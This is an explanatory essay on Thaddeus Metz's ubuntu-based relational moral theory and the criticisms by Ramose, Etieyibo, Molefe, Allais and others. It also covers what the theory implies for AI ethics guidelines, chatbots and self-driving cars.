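# Criticisms of Thaddeus Metz's ubuntu theory and their bearing on AI ethics

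## What does Metz's theory say?

Ubuntu, which translates roughly as "humanness", is a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, which include Zulu and Xhosa. It also names the ethical ideal of becoming a good person through one's relations with others. Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, has built a general theory of right and wrong from this ideal and related sub-Saharan thought. Other philosophers have raised serious objections to the theory, and those objections also bear on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems should treat people and whether people could owe such systems anything.

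The saying most often associated with ubuntu is "a person is a person through other persons". Read as a description, it is close to a truism, since nobody grows up without parents or a society. Metz (2011) warns in *An African Theory of Moral Status* that readers from outside Africa tend to stop at this reading and miss a moral claim. The second "person" in the saying is a term of praise. In this usage, one can be more or less of a person, and the goal of a life is to become a full person by relating to others in the right way. Desmond Tutu, who chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission after apartheid, described someone with ubuntu as generous, hospitable, caring and ready to share.

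Much Western philosophy uses "person" differently, to mean any being with full moral status, however it behaves. A cruel man is fully a person in this sense, though hardly one in the African sense. Metz keeps the two senses apart by using "moral status" only for the Western one. In *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory* (2025), a reply to his critics, he faults one of them for conflating moral status with virtue.

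### The search for a principle

Metz turned to ubuntu when he was new to Johannesburg and needed African material for his ethics students. In *The Motivation for "Toward an African Moral Theory"*, he explains that ubuntu sayings did not give him enough to work with. He imagines a judge who must sentence someone who has clearly broken a just law. Telling the judge that good people deal with others positively does not help. A list of values such as compassion and respect helps little more, because the judge still has to decide whether to show compassion to the victim or to the offender.

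Metz collects moral judgements that are common in African thought, looks for one principle that explains them all, and compares that principle with the two best-known Western theories, utilitarianism and Kantianism. According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, while according to Kantianism, the right act respects each person's capacity for rational choice.

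Metz's 2007 article "Toward an African Moral Theory", which he later revised for Ukpokolo's *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017), starts from twelve moral judgements. Six are as familiar in the West as in Africa, such as the judgement that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money or to break a promise for a small gain. The other six, which Metz finds more often in Africa, are that it is wrong, at least to some degree, to make policy despite dissent, to punish mainly for retribution, to create wealth mainly by competing, to distribute wealth by individual rights rather than need, to ignore other people and communal customs, and to remain unmarried and childless. He presents these six as tendencies, not as beliefs that every African society holds, and critics dispute whether they are enough to make the theory African.

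Metz looks for a principle that would explain all twelve. The reading of ubuntu that he regards as dominant starts from self-realisation, so I should help others because helping makes me more fully a person. He thinks the good it does *them* is a better reason. He also objects that this reading seems to let you kill an innocent person for a kidney if you will die without one and nobody will give you theirs, because your own development is what ultimately matters and you must stay alive to develop. Metz therefore keeps the famous saying's emphasis on relationships but does not base right action on becoming a person. In 2007 he based it on harmony between people, which Tutu had called the greatest good.

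The method measures how well a principle fits judgements that people already hold, and this limits what it can prove. In 2007 Metz did not yet believe the theory. He claimed only that it explained the African judgements better than its African rivals did. By the time he published *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022), he had come to believe it, and he argued there that it also does better than the leading Western theories at explaining judgements that Westerners share.

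### Identity and solidarity

Metz replaces the metaphor of "harmony" with two relations that he can define. People share *identity* when they think of themselves as a "we" and cooperate on shared ends. Its opposite is division, in which people set an "I" against a "you" or a "they" and try to defeat each other's ends. People show *solidarity* when they care about one another and act to improve one another's lives for the other's sake. Its opposite is ill-will, whose clearest forms are cruelty and pleasure in another's misfortune, though indifference is also a failure of solidarity.

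The 2022 book describes each relation in more detail, as Woodard explains in *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory*. Identifying with others involves being disposed to think of oneself as part of a "we", enjoying belonging, coordinating with the others, and being willing to do so for their sake or for the sake of the relationship. Solidarity involves paying attention to someone to understand them, sympathising with them, and acting out of compassion or altruism to improve their condition. This can mean improving their character as well as their comfort.

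Either relation can occur without the other. Managers and workers may all speak of "our firm" and cooperate every day while caring little for each other. Conversely, Metz imagines two strangers in separate rooms who each press a button that benefits the other. They may even care about each other, but they have no sense of a "we" and no common project.

Identity alone can even be sinister. Members of the party that enforced apartheid, for example, had a strong sense of common purpose. Metz values solidarity alone more than identity alone, and the two together most. He calls the combination a communal relationship and compares it to friendship, or to love in a broad sense. His usual model is a good family.

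He then applies this principle to the twelve judgements. Killing, deceiving and stealing are unfriendly acts because they involve no shared ends and usually leave the victim worse off. Deciding by consensus keeps the minority inside the "we". Ritual and custom are ways of taking part in a common life, and having children enlarges it. In the imagined judge's case, a Kantian would consider what the offender deserves and a utilitarian what will deter crime, whereas Metz's principle probably favours a sentence that reconciles the offender with the victims.

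### From promoting relationships to respecting a capacity

Metz has stated the principle of right action in two main forms. In the early form, an action is right insofar as it "promotes shared identity among people grounded on good-will" and wrong insofar as it fails to do so and tends to encourage division and ill-will. Good-will here means solidarity. Communal relationships are the basic good in this form, and the agent's task is to bring about more of them.

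Metz already knew that this principle needed restrictions. If harmony is only a goal, an agent should betray or injure someone whenever doing so would produce slightly more harmony later. The philosopher Allen Wood made this objection in a symposium on the article, and Metz fully accepted it in his reply, *Ubuntu as a Moral Theory*. Wood had proposed that agents should live harmoniously instead of maximising harmony, and Metz granted that one could equally speak of prizing or respecting it. At the time, he was more inclined to keep harmony as the goal and restrict how agents could pursue it. One version barred them from using serious discord to produce harmony, except against people who had themselves been discordant. Another barred them from degrading the dignity that individuals have because they are capable of harmonious relationships.

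That last idea became the foundation of the theory. In the 2022 book, the capacity for communal relationships has the highest value, and agents owe their duties to the individuals who have it. Woodard describes the change using the standard distinction between promoting a value and honouring it. Promoting a value means bringing about as much of it as possible, while honouring it means treating its bearers in certain ways, even when doing something else would produce more of it. For Metz, honouring the capacity means not stunting or impeding it in anyone, entering into communal relationships with others, and helping them form such relationships with third parties. Agents do, though, have some extra reason to help people with whom they already have ties.

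One of Metz's examples, with some details added, shows the difference. A peacekeeper finds men trying to kill a woman merely because of her ethnicity, and can protect her only by shooting them. Suppose the attackers have a large and affectionate circle of friends, while the woman lives alone and knows almost nobody. On the early principle without restrictions, the peacekeeper would have to ask which outcome leaves more communal relationship in the world, and the answer might favour the attackers. On the later principle, this comparison is irrelevant because the woman is capable of communal relationships, however few she has, and the men are misusing the same capacity. Metz explains that respect for this capacity can permit unfriendly acts that prevent or correct greater unfriendliness that others began.

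Many critics address the earlier form of Metz's theory. For example, Farland (2007), in *'African Intuitions' and Moral Theory*, takes Metz to hold that agents must always promote harmony in the community. An objection to making relationships the basic good applies directly to that view, but needs further argument to apply to a theory in which agents owe duties to individuals.

### Which beings matter, and how much

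The later principle needs an account of who has the capacity and how much it counts. Metz had already given one in the 2011 article, as a theory of moral status. A being has moral status if others can wrong *it* and owe it duties directly. Someone who destroys a football may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the ball. Metz also holds that moral status comes in degrees. A driver who must run over either a mouse or a human adult should hit the mouse, and Metz thinks the best explanation is that the mouse has a lower moral status rather than none.

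Metz sorts theories of moral status by where they locate its source. Individualist theories locate it in something internal to the being, such as rationality for Kantians or the capacity for pleasure and pain for many utilitarians. Holist theories attribute moral status to groups, such as species or ecosystems. Relational theories locate its source in some interaction between one being and another. Beings can belong to the same group without interacting, as elephants in Kenya and elephants in India do. They can also interact without forming a group, as an elephant and the tourist on its back do.

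Metz considers several theories that tie moral status to the relationships beings actually have. The American philosopher Nel Noddings, in her early work on the ethics of care, limited direct duties to those who do or would respond to one's caring. That leaves out starving strangers who would never respond to the person who fed them, and people with dementia who can no longer respond to anyone. Remarks by Tutu suggest that the communal relationship itself has moral status, and remarks by the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti suggest that individuals have it as members of a community. Metz attributes neither theory to the man who inspired it. These last two views exclude hermits and prisoners in solitary confinement, though we can surely wrong them.

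Metz's solution is to ask what relationships a being *could* have. A hermit could live in friendship with others even if he never does, and a distant stranger could become a friend. This view is modal relationalism, "modal" because it is based on possible relationships rather than actual ones.

A being can take part in a communal relationship as a subject or as an object. A subject must be able to think of itself as part of a "we", seek shared ends, sympathise with others and act for their sake. An object doesn't need these abilities, or even the ability to respond, but typical human beings must be able to think of it as part of a "we", share its goals, sympathise with it, and benefit or harm it. Whether something can be an object thus depends partly on its own nature and partly on ours.

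In Metz's sense, a being is "able" to do or undergo something if it could without a change in its nature, which the 2022 book also describes as its biological constitution. Someone who is asleep, drunk, ill or unwilling to sympathise is still capable of being a subject, and a creature that nobody has discovered, or that people fear or find disgusting, can still be an object. These obstacles are contingent and do not affect moral status. Mere potential is not enough, however. An early embryo may develop the capacity for communal relationships but does not yet have it. Metz chose capacity over potential because he judges early abortion permissible and infanticide wrong.

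In Metz's theory, beings that can be both subjects and objects have full moral status. This amounts to dignity, a superlative worth that calls for respect and grounds human rights. Beings that can only be objects have partial status, which comes in degrees, and those that can be neither have none.

Only large differences in capacity affect the ranking. If humans were far better able to identify and show solidarity with dogs than with mice, dogs would have a higher status than mice. But if humans were only slightly better able to do so with dogs than with cats, dogs would not rank above cats. In Metz's image, a being whose capacity comes close to another's gets pulled into the same orbit. By the same reasoning, a shy adult has as much dignity as a gregarious one.

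An ordinary human adult, then, has full status, since she can befriend others and they can befriend her. A dog has only partial status, because people can treat it as one of the family, help it get what it wants and make its life better, but on Metz's account it cannot be a subject. He makes a limited exception for chimpanzees and gorillas because they show some sympathy and act on it. Some human beings are harder cases for the theory than these animals. Metz still holds that it is wrong to sacrifice an animal's urgent interests to trivial human ones, as in hunting for sport, although human interests come first when both are urgent.

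In Metz's theory, a rock has no moral status at all. Someone might grow fond of a rock, name it and even speak of "the two of us", but solidarity with it is impossible because nothing anyone does can make its life go better or worse. Plants lack moral status for the same reason, as Calcott and Earp note in *Relational Moral Philosophy Needs Relational Moral Psychology*. A redwood can be a fine specimen of its kind, much as a knife can be a good knife, but Metz thinks neither has a life that could be good or bad. Any animals that have neither intentions nor a welfare of their own would also lack moral status, and Metz wonders whether spiders and their relatives are among them.

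## Is it an African theory or a Western system?

Metz calls his theory African, but several philosophers doubt that it is. He built it with precise definitions, a single principle and imagined cases, which are the standard tools of English-speaking moral philosophy. Some critics object to this method, some to what he left out, and others to the contrast with the West that he relies on.

### A foreign method

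Mogobe Ramose, a South African philosopher known for his own work on ubuntu, replied to Metz in 2007 in "But Hans Kelsen Was Not Born in Africa". Kelsen was an Austrian jurist who argued that all the rules of a legal system get their validity from one basic norm. Ramose thought Metz was looking for something similar in ethics, and that African ethics did not need it. He pointed to the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu and the Congolese theologian Bénézet Bujo, who had both analysed African morality systematically without looking for such a norm.

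Ramose also thought that anyone who seeks a single principle is really seeking "immutability, essentiality and eternity". Metz replied that this does not follow, because he was looking only for what lay behind "tendencies, not essences" (quoted in Futter, *Ethical Methodology in Metz's Theory of Ubuntu*). It may take a handful of principles to explain all the duties, but nobody will know until someone has searched hard for a single one.

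Wiredu's example does not help Ramose much. Wiredu had written that, for the Akan people of Ghana, "sympathetic impartiality is the first principle of all morals", and Ramose credited him with naming a principle around which Akan morality revolves. In a footnote, Metz remarked that if Wiredu shared Metz's aim and method, then by Ramose's standard Wiredu had not produced an African theory either. Bujo gives Ramose better support, because he thought that when Africans settle moral norms, they also draw on things that reason alone cannot justify.

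Ramose based his own interpretation of ubuntu on the etymology of the word, and he argued that Metz's analytic method disqualified his theory from being African. Metz answered that a moral theory counts as African if its author defends it by drawing on beliefs that are common among sub-Saharan peoples, especially beliefs that are more common there than in the West. These beliefs need not be unique to Africa or held by everyone there. Baseball is American in much the same sense, although the Japanese also play it and many Americans do not.

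The definition includes nothing about method. Metz wrote that if Western scientists proved that a plant indigenous to South Africa has healing powers, it would still make sense to call the treatment South African.

This analogy fits only part of what Metz did. The plant grew before any scientist tested it, whereas Metz composed his principle himself. A closer comparison would be a drug that a laboratory makes from one compound in a traditional remedy. People who use the remedy could fairly say that the drug comes from their medicine but is not the same as it.

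### Making African morality "less African"

Edwin Etieyibo (2016), a philosopher at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, describes Metz's theory as a case of "cultural imperialism" in *African Philosophy in the Eyes of the West*. He starts from the African American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who wrote that black Americans suffered from a "double-consciousness", a sense of always looking at themselves through the eyes of others. Etieyibo thinks something similar happens to African philosophy when people judge it by how well it fits a supposedly superior Western model. A Nigerian could make this mistake as easily as a Canadian, and Etieyibo does not accuse Metz of meaning to belittle anyone.

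Etieyibo's evidence is the restriction in Metz's theory that stops agents from sacrificing an individual for harmony. In Metz's example, it forbids a doctor from killing a healthy patient to give her organs to three others. Etieyibo argues that an ethic that really puts the community first may permit this, and that Metz forbids it only because Western liberals put individual rights first. He compares Metz's theory to a reading of Thomas Aquinas that leaves out God. If ubuntu ranks the community above individual freedom, he writes, "then let it be collectivist". He thinks people in the West did the same before the Enlightenment.

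That "perhaps" is the weak point in his case. Etieyibo names no African community or thinker who would approve of what the doctor does, and he says he does not deny that individual rights are valuable. If most people in the region would condemn the killing, then a principle that forbids it fits African morality better than one that allows it, regardless of what Western liberals think.

Etieyibo renewed the charge in a 2023 article on business ethics, objecting to attempts to make African morality "less African" and asking philosophers to recognise "the equality of theoretical contributions from different peoples". In his 2025 reply, Metz asks why anyone should believe that a people has already worked out everything about right and wrong. He thinks every long-standing tradition has some insights and some gaps that other traditions might fill. In Africa, for example, education and jobs have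 often depended on gender, apparently with the approval of some philosophers, and Metz sees no reason to build that into a moral theory. He argues that Etieyibo could reject all such selection among a tradition's ideas only by becoming a relativist, and that relativism refutes itself because its defenders present it as true for everyone.

Metz adds that each side learns from and corrects the other, so he considers "imperialism" an unfair word for the exchange. He has also argued, on the basis of African values, that "the West should become less Western".

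The argument about relativism does not apply to Etieyibo's position. He had already written in the 2016 article that African peoples are "not omniscient and infallible", and that someone can reject a single universal method in philosophy without being a relativist. He can therefore accept that African morality contains errors, and even that moral truth is the same everywhere. He objects to interpreters silently correcting an error and presenting the result as ubuntu. He thinks they should point out the error and leave it in the interpretation. Metz is open about his corrections, which answers part of this complaint.

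Believing in universal moral truth does not settle who decides what counts as an error. Metz keeps from African thought what a global audience of contemporary philosophers could accept. Yet he also describes African thought as "grossly under-represented on the global stage", so much of that audience will know little about the tradition it is judging. A person who believes in universal moral truth can therefore doubt that this audience is the best judge of it. Western theories have to pass the same test, however, which makes the test less one-sided than the word "imperialism" implies.

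### Ancestors and other omissions

Metz's largest omission is religion and the metaphysics that goes with it. Many African peoples believe that ancestors, wise members of a clan who have survived the death of their bodies, continue to guide the living. Many African thinkers also speak of vital force, an unseen energy from God that is present in everything to some degree. Mofolo, in *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory*, describes a hierarchy that runs from God through deities and ancestors to humans, animals and the rest of nature. On this view, people who disobey the ancestors may suffer illness or disaster until they make amends.

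Such beliefs give people particular duties. Among the Shona of Zimbabwe, clans have a spiritual kinship with certain animals, and someone whose totem is the goat must not eat goats or ridicule them. Metz's principle could also support this custom, since sharing customs is one way of living as a "we". But his reason would be the person's relationship with the rest of the clan, whereas the traditional reason is the kinship with the goat.

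In the preface to his 2022 book, Metz admits that he sometimes gave up what some would consider "Africanness" for the sake of what non-Africans could accept. He says people can use his principle to decide how to treat ancestors, if ancestors exist, but the principle does not depend on their existence. His reasons are that a claim about what exists never implies, by itself, a claim about what anyone ought to do, and that philosophers from many cultures would not accept an argument that began with ancestors. Mofolo thinks an African moral theory is incomplete without metaphysics, but concludes that Metz's choice was deliberate and reasonable for someone who wanted to defend a theory beyond Africa.

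Katrin Flikschuh, a political philosopher at the London School of Economics, attacks the first reason. Metz bases the moral status of persons on properties that are supposed to give them value. *How not to ground an African moral theory* (Flikschuh 2025) argues that this is itself moral metaphysics. If so, Metz breaks his own rule against deriving values from facts. Flikschuh asks whether he rejects metaphysics in general or only African metaphysics, and whether philosophers ought to be as open to African accounts of what exists as they are to Western ones.

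Metz's method suggests an answer to the charge that he derives a value from a fact. His claim that the human capacity for friendship deserves respect is already a moral one, and he supports it by showing how many moral judgements it explains, rather than by deducing human dignity from the bare fact that people have this capacity.

However, someone who believes in ancestors can argue the same way. She can start from the moral claim that the living owe the ancestors respect, and support it by showing how many African judgements about ritual, land and family it explains. The gap between facts and values therefore gives Metz no reason to keep the capacity and drop the ancestors. He has to rely on his other reason, that an international audience would not accept the ancestors, which again raises the question of why that audience should decide.

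Andanda and Düwell (2024), in *Individualistic Versus Relational Ethics*, suggest that philosophers can study the social function of ancestors without deciding whether they exist. A theory built this way could keep the role of ancestors in moral life and still make sense to people who do not believe in them.

### The contrast with the West

Pamela Andanda, a legal scholar in Johannesburg, and Marcus Düwell, a philosopher in Darmstadt, raise a broader objection to the claim that opens Metz's book. Metz claims that the major Western moral theories of the last two centuries share an individualist premise, and that a relational theory can fill the gaps this premise leaves. Andanda and Düwell doubt that these theories share such a premise. Kant based dignity on capacities that all human beings share, and he thought good judgement involves putting oneself in everyone else's position. People who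 recognise one another's rights form a community by doing so. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, wanted agents to judge from the point of view of the universe, which is far from an individualist standpoint.

In the 1995 case in which South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty, Justice Langa described ubuntu as a culture that emphasises interdependence and also entitles each person to "unconditional respect, dignity, value and acceptance". If this description is fair, individual dignity is not a Western import, and Etieyibo's charge is much weaker. But Langa was interpreting a modern constitution, so his description is not neutral evidence about older traditions.

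Metz compares Kant and the utilitarians, who left a large body of texts, with a philosophy that present-day intellectuals have reconstructed from mainly unwritten sources, partly in response to Western ideas. Andanda and Düwell note that one distinction scholars use for this purpose, between liberals and communitarians, comes from debates in the twentieth-century United States. Some of the contrast between Africa and the West may therefore come from the reconstruction.

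Metz replies that he uses labels such as "African" and "Western" for what is prominent in a body of thought, not for what is essential or unique to it. "Individualist" describes the values a theory mainly relies on for justification, not the rest of the culture that produced it. On this usage, Kant's ethics is individualist because it rests on each person's rational capacity, however much Kant valued community. This usage also makes the distinction less sharp than the labels suggest, because a capacity for friendship also belongs to an individual.

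Metz has a stronger reply on the value of looking for differences. Andanda and Düwell want to build on what traditions share, such as the golden rule and respect for human dignity. But the golden rule gives no clear answer when a burden has to fall on somebody. And people who agree that dignity matters may still disagree about whether a doctor may help a patient to die, because the answer depends on whether dignity comes from being a living human, being able to make one's own choices, or being able to love and be loved.

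The philosopher Lucy Allais accepts more of Metz's work than Ramose does. In *Humanness and Harmony*, Allais (2022) agrees that ubuntu is an important value and that Metz has given it clear content, but she rejects deriving all right and wrong from that one value. She finds the resulting theory implausible as ethics and does not think it is African "in any significant sense".

The definition that Metz gave Ramose only partly supports calling his theory African, because the word describes the material he draws on better than the theory itself. Judgements in favour of consensus and reconciliation may well be common in sub-Saharan Africa, but the view that they all follow from a single principle is not. In 2007 Metz claimed that nobody writing in English had yet made it their main aim to find such a principle by systematic analysis. In 2022 he wrote that his project "has not involved representing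 indigenous African morality".

### Who speaks for African values in AI ethics?

Writers on AI ethics often turn to ubuntu as a corrective to Western individualism. According to Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), a blog essay that the University of Cape Town republished, they usually list problems such as bias, loss of privacy and the extraction of data from poorer countries, introduce ubuntu as the alternative, and praise care and solidarity in general terms, but rarely explain what anyone should do differently.

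Metz's theory avoids this fault because it has a definite principle from which people can draw conclusions, and he applied it to AI himself in a 2021 chapter. But the objections to its African character limit what people writing AI guidelines could claim for it. This is an inference, since Ramose, Etieyibo, Flikschuh and Allais did not direct their objections at AI guidelines. If a company based its chatbot's rules on Metz's principle and told an African regulator that the chatbot follows African values, Metz's own description of his work would not support that claim. He calls himself an outsider, chose his materials with an international audience in mind, and writes that "there is no single African ethic".

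African philosophers disagree about whether ubuntu is worth keeping. In "The End of Ubuntu" (2013), Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued from conditions in present-day South Africa that its time is over. Metz replied that it was just beginning. Matolino's "A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu" (2015) restated the case for abandoning it both as a way of life and as an ethical theory. A review of the exchange, "Is it the end or just the beginning of ubuntu?" (2017), supported Metz, questioning whether conditions in one country are a good reason to give up a moral theory. Even if the review is right, the company could not tell the regulator that African thinkers agree on ubuntu.

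The company's rules might still be good. If people's capacity for relationships is a reason not to build a chatbot that draws lonely users away from their friends, that reason applies outside Africa too. The company can give it to the regulator to judge, without claiming to represent African thought. Andanda and Düwell would probably welcome this, since they cite AI as a field where people with different worldviews need to agree on principles and where sharp oppositions between traditions may not help.

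Sometimes, though, including what Metz omits would change a guideline's content. Afrika Techno Policy discusses work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who use ubuntu to criticise the mines, electronic waste and other infrastructure that AI companies depend on in Africa. In their account, nature is part of a chain of relationships that includes ancestors, deities and future generations, so polluting a river breaks a spiritual order as well as harming the people who drink from it. In Metz's theory, the river has no moral status and the ancestors have no essential role. A guideline based on his principle could still condemn the pollution for harming people and animals, but it would omit what some of the people living there may consider the most important reason.

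Mensah and van Wynsberghe are also selective. They reject patriarchal versions of ubuntu, much as Metz rejects unequal treatment of women, but they do so from an African feminist standpoint and with attention to women farmers and caregivers whom the mines and waste sites displace or harm. A company that wants to claim local support for its rules about such sites would have to consult these women, who might not choose the same parts of the tradition as an international audience of philosophers would.

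## Does it give relationships the wrong place, and what would that mean for how AI acts?

Even if Metz is right about what friendship is, he may be wrong about its place in morality. In *Relational Ethics and Partiality* (2017), Motsamai Molefe agrees with him that African ethics favours partiality, which means giving some people's interests more weight because of one's ties to them. But Molefe thinks Metz should start from the person rather than the relationship.

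### The drowning daughter

A parent hears screams from a river and finds two people drowning. One of them calls out, and the parent recognises her as their daughter. The parent has time to save only one of them.

Almost everyone would accept that the parent may save the daughter. Molefe asks what the parent should be thinking about. The natural answer is the girl herself, who is about to die. But if relationships are the basic value, the ultimate reason to save her seems to be that their bond is worth honouring. Philosophers call this the focus problem. Molefe quotes Simon Keller's complaint that a parent who acts for this reason cares less about the child than about "a role that he wants you to fill".

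Molefe also uses one of Metz's own arguments against him. Metz rejected the self-realisation reading of ubuntu because it makes my own improvement my reason for helping you. A similar objection seems to apply to Metz's view, in which I help you for the sake of our relationship.

Solidarity means caring about others for their own sake, but Molefe argues that it does not solve the problem because Metz always joins it to identity, the sense of being a "we". A stranger who pulls the girl out shows goodwill, but the two do not see each other as members of one group, so Molefe concludes that on Metz's theory the rescue "does not yet count as a right action". He thinks Mother Teresa's work for the poor would not count either, because her "we" took in all the children of God, which is too broad for a theory modelled on family and friendship.

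This conclusion is too strong. Metz wrote in 2007 that goodwill without shared identity "is morally more valuable than the converse", and that the two together are better still. Molefe quotes this ranking himself, but ranking second does not make an act wrong. The stranger's rescue also involves some shared identity, because the girl is trying to stay alive, the stranger takes up that aim, and they cooperate for a few minutes.

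A smaller oddity remains, because the same rescue is still worth more when the parent carries it out. Metz's defenders could say that the parent need only think about the girl, and that only a philosopher explaining later why the act was right needs to mention the relationship. The parent would then avoid an odd thought, but the explanation would be just as odd.

### From the relationship to the person

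Molefe criticised the principle of honouring relationships. In a note, he set aside Metz's other principle, which is based on the dignity of people capable of relationships. In 2010 Metz was unsure which of the two was more fundamental, but in the 2022 book he settled on dignity. On this view, the parent and the stranger have the same basic reason to save the girl, her own dignity, so the focus problem is much weaker.

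But the other person in the river has the same dignity, so dignity cannot explain why the parent may choose the daughter. Metz still needs the extra reason that existing ties provide. A promise works in much the same way. If I promise you a lift to the hospital, I owe the lift to you, not to the promise, but I might not have owed it at all without the promise.

A further question is how much extra weight a tie should have. Etieyibo asked whether a parent should buy a son a toy or new shoes, or instead send a stranger abroad a textbook or a farming tool that the stranger needs to subsist. In his 2025 reply to critics, Metz says the answer depends on whether the son has other toys, and whether his old shoes are worn through or scruffy enough to draw attention at social functions. He concludes that the moderate interests of people close to us, though not their trivial ones, can come before the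 urgent interests of strangers. Someone who approves of the parent's choice at the river could easily reject this conclusion, because the two needs in that case were equal.

The move from relationships to persons may also have made the theory individualist. In 2007 Metz read ubuntu as placing basic moral value in the relationships between people rather than in the people themselves. He now finds that value in a capacity that each individual has. Molefe calls a theory individualist if it explains right action by something internal to a person, as the later theory does. Metz (2014) resists the label because a capacity to relate, unlike a capacity for pleasure, can't be described without mentioning other people. Both are partly right, since the later theory is individualist about whom we owe duties to, but relational about why we owe them and what they are. Metz loses a neat contrast with Kant,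 but he no longer has to say that the parent saves the girl for the sake of the bond.

Woodard doubts that the capacity for communal relationships can be the basic value. We usually value a capacity for what people do with it, so this one seems to get its value from the relationships. If Metz accepts this, relationships are the basic value again. If he denies it, he has to explain why the capacity gives us reason to use it only in good ways, since people can also use it to build a toxic relationship that makes everyone in it miserable. Metz could answer that such a relationship is not communal, because solidarity means making one another's lives better. But that only shows which uses he recommends, not why the capacity's value gives us reason to prefer them.

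Woodard also sketches a rival theory, in which well-being is the basic value and friendly relationships matter because they contribute so much to it. The theory builds on the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye, who based morality on the common good. Metz objects that a theory of this kind cannot explain why it is wrong not to greet people, since a greeting is a way of expressing respect, not of producing benefits. Woodard answers that a community's practice of showing respect is good because people's lives go better with it. Someone who greets an elder takes part in this practice and need not be thinking about well-being. Woodard accepts that, on this view, people should reform or drop the practice if it turned out to make their lives worse.

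### One's own life

Molefe's other objection concerns agent-related partiality, the priority people give to their own lives and projects. Suppose you have saved enough for a doctorate in philosophy, your aim for years, and a friend needs the money for a first degree. Paying for your friend's degree shows both identity and solidarity, but paying for your own seems to lack identity, so Molefe thinks Metz would have to tell you to pay for your friend's. Your doctorate would bring you into the community of philosophers, but that doesn't change the conclusion, because Metz gives existing ties priority over ties you might form later.

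Molefe also imagines someone who would have a more fulfilling life single, perhaps making art that nobody else ever sees. In the 2022 book, Metz still counted staying single and childless as wrong to some degree. Molefe adds that even if Metz could accept such a life, he would do so for the wrong reason, since the artist's projects would matter only for what they contributed to relationships.

Metz's 2025 reply to critics cites Molefe only on moral status and does not answer him on partiality. It does discuss solitude, in response to Qingjuan Sun's argument that Confucianism addresses being alone more fully than Metz does. Metz's theory easily allows people to withdraw for a while to become better at treating others well. He finds it harder to accommodate someone who just wants to be left alone, because on his theory people have, roughly, a duty to come closer to one another. He suggests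 that a hermit may have a right to do wrong, in which case others would have no right to force him into company. He also suggests that people owe friendliness to themselves as well as to others. They would then have to balance the two, and might sometimes need to withdraw.

A right to do wrong protects the single artist from interfering neighbours, but it still implies that he is doing something wrong by staying single. That wrong could be slight, since other reasons can outweigh it and a single person can have close friends, but this will not satisfy someone who sees nothing wrong with staying single.

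Duties to oneself are more useful in the case of the doctorate. You have the same capacity for relationships as your friend, so your education should count as much as hers. But if a first degree would do her more good than a doctorate would do you, giving the two of you equal weight would still send the money to her. You would also normally wrong nobody by giving up the doctorate for her sake, so you need a permission to put your own project first rather than a duty to do so. Friendship may provide part of that permission, because a friend who cares about you for your own sake will not expect you to drop your life's work whenever she could use the money.

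### Freedom and conflict

Anthony Oyowe (2013) argues that Metz's theory cannot be communitarian and also support human rights. One of his examples is a gay person in a community that sees homosexuality as a threat to its harmony. If freedom takes priority whenever it conflicts with harmony, the theory is really liberal. If harmony takes priority, people have rights only as long as those rights do not disturb it. If the two count equally, the theory gives no guidance when they conflict.

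Metz replied in 2014 that his theory has one basic value, the capacity for communal relationships, and that he had never proposed two. Agents must respect this capacity, which includes leaving people free. On this view, locking a man up for having gay sex would be extremely unfriendly and would stunt his ability to befriend others.

This deals with Oyowe's example, but Oyowe also discusses a harder one from Metz's earlier work, in which an innocent man has a virulent disease and others lock him in a room to protect themselves. Metz usually reserves unfriendly treatment for people who were unfriendly first, and this man has done nothing wrong. The best explanation for confining him is that the people he might infect have dignity too. The conflict is then between different individuals' claims, not between freedom and harmony. Oyowe himself accepts that a more fundamental right can limit a lesser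 one, but Metz's single value does not settle which claim is weightier.

Allais also questions whether human rights can rest on the single value of ubuntu, and responded to the 2022 book in *Relations, communing, and intuitions* (2025). Torture shows why one might doubt that they can. The victim's first complaint is surely about the pain, not the torturer's unfriendliness. Metz can reply that hurting people is one way of being unfriendly, since solidarity includes caring how their lives go. But then the pain seems to explain much more of what is wrong with torture than the lack of friendship does.

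Matolino, who had earlier argued that the time of ubuntu was over, objected in 2025 that a relational ethic can meet hostility only with peaceful measures such as prevention, rehabilitation and forgiveness, as Metz reports it. Some relational ethicists accept this limit, but Metz would let a peacekeeper shoot attackers and would also allow punishment. Mary Carman, a philosopher of emotion, argues that respect for people's capacity for relationships can also call for anger. Metz agrees, though he thinks anger has more to do with good character than with right action, so a peacekeeper who shoots calmly does nothing wrong but may be a better person if also angry with the attackers.

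One can infer that a chatbot should not treat harmony as its goal. If a user writes that her partner hits her, a chatbot that always tries to mend relationships might suggest talking things over. Metz's later principle would support advising her to get somewhere safe and call the police.

### Four arguments about machines

Metz wrote about AI in "African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility", a chapter in Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021). He treats machines as tools. If a self-driving car does not stop for pedestrians, he blames whoever made it or allowed it on the street when they knew, or should have known, how it would behave. He argues against the utilitarian proposal that designers should program machines to produce as much well-being as possible, counting everyone equally. The proposal appeals to programmers partly because they can hope to quantify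 well-being.

Metz first argues from dignity, using the case of a self-driving car that can get two critically injured passengers to hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. A utilitarian car would kill the pedestrian to save the passengers, but Metz thinks the pedestrian's right to life forbids it. This argument does not depend on his own theory. He says it works regardless of what gives people their dignity, so a Kantian could accept it too.

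Metz uses an example about weapons to argue from group rights. If foreign powers enslaved a small African people and forced them to mine minerals, and enough foreigners benefited, a weapon guided by utilitarianism would help the enslavers. Metz thinks a just weapon would help the people resist, and he cites the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which gives peoples a right to resist domination. His own theory offers little support for group rights, since it gives moral status to individuals and not to groups. But the example does not really need group rights, because slavery violates the rights of each person enslaved.

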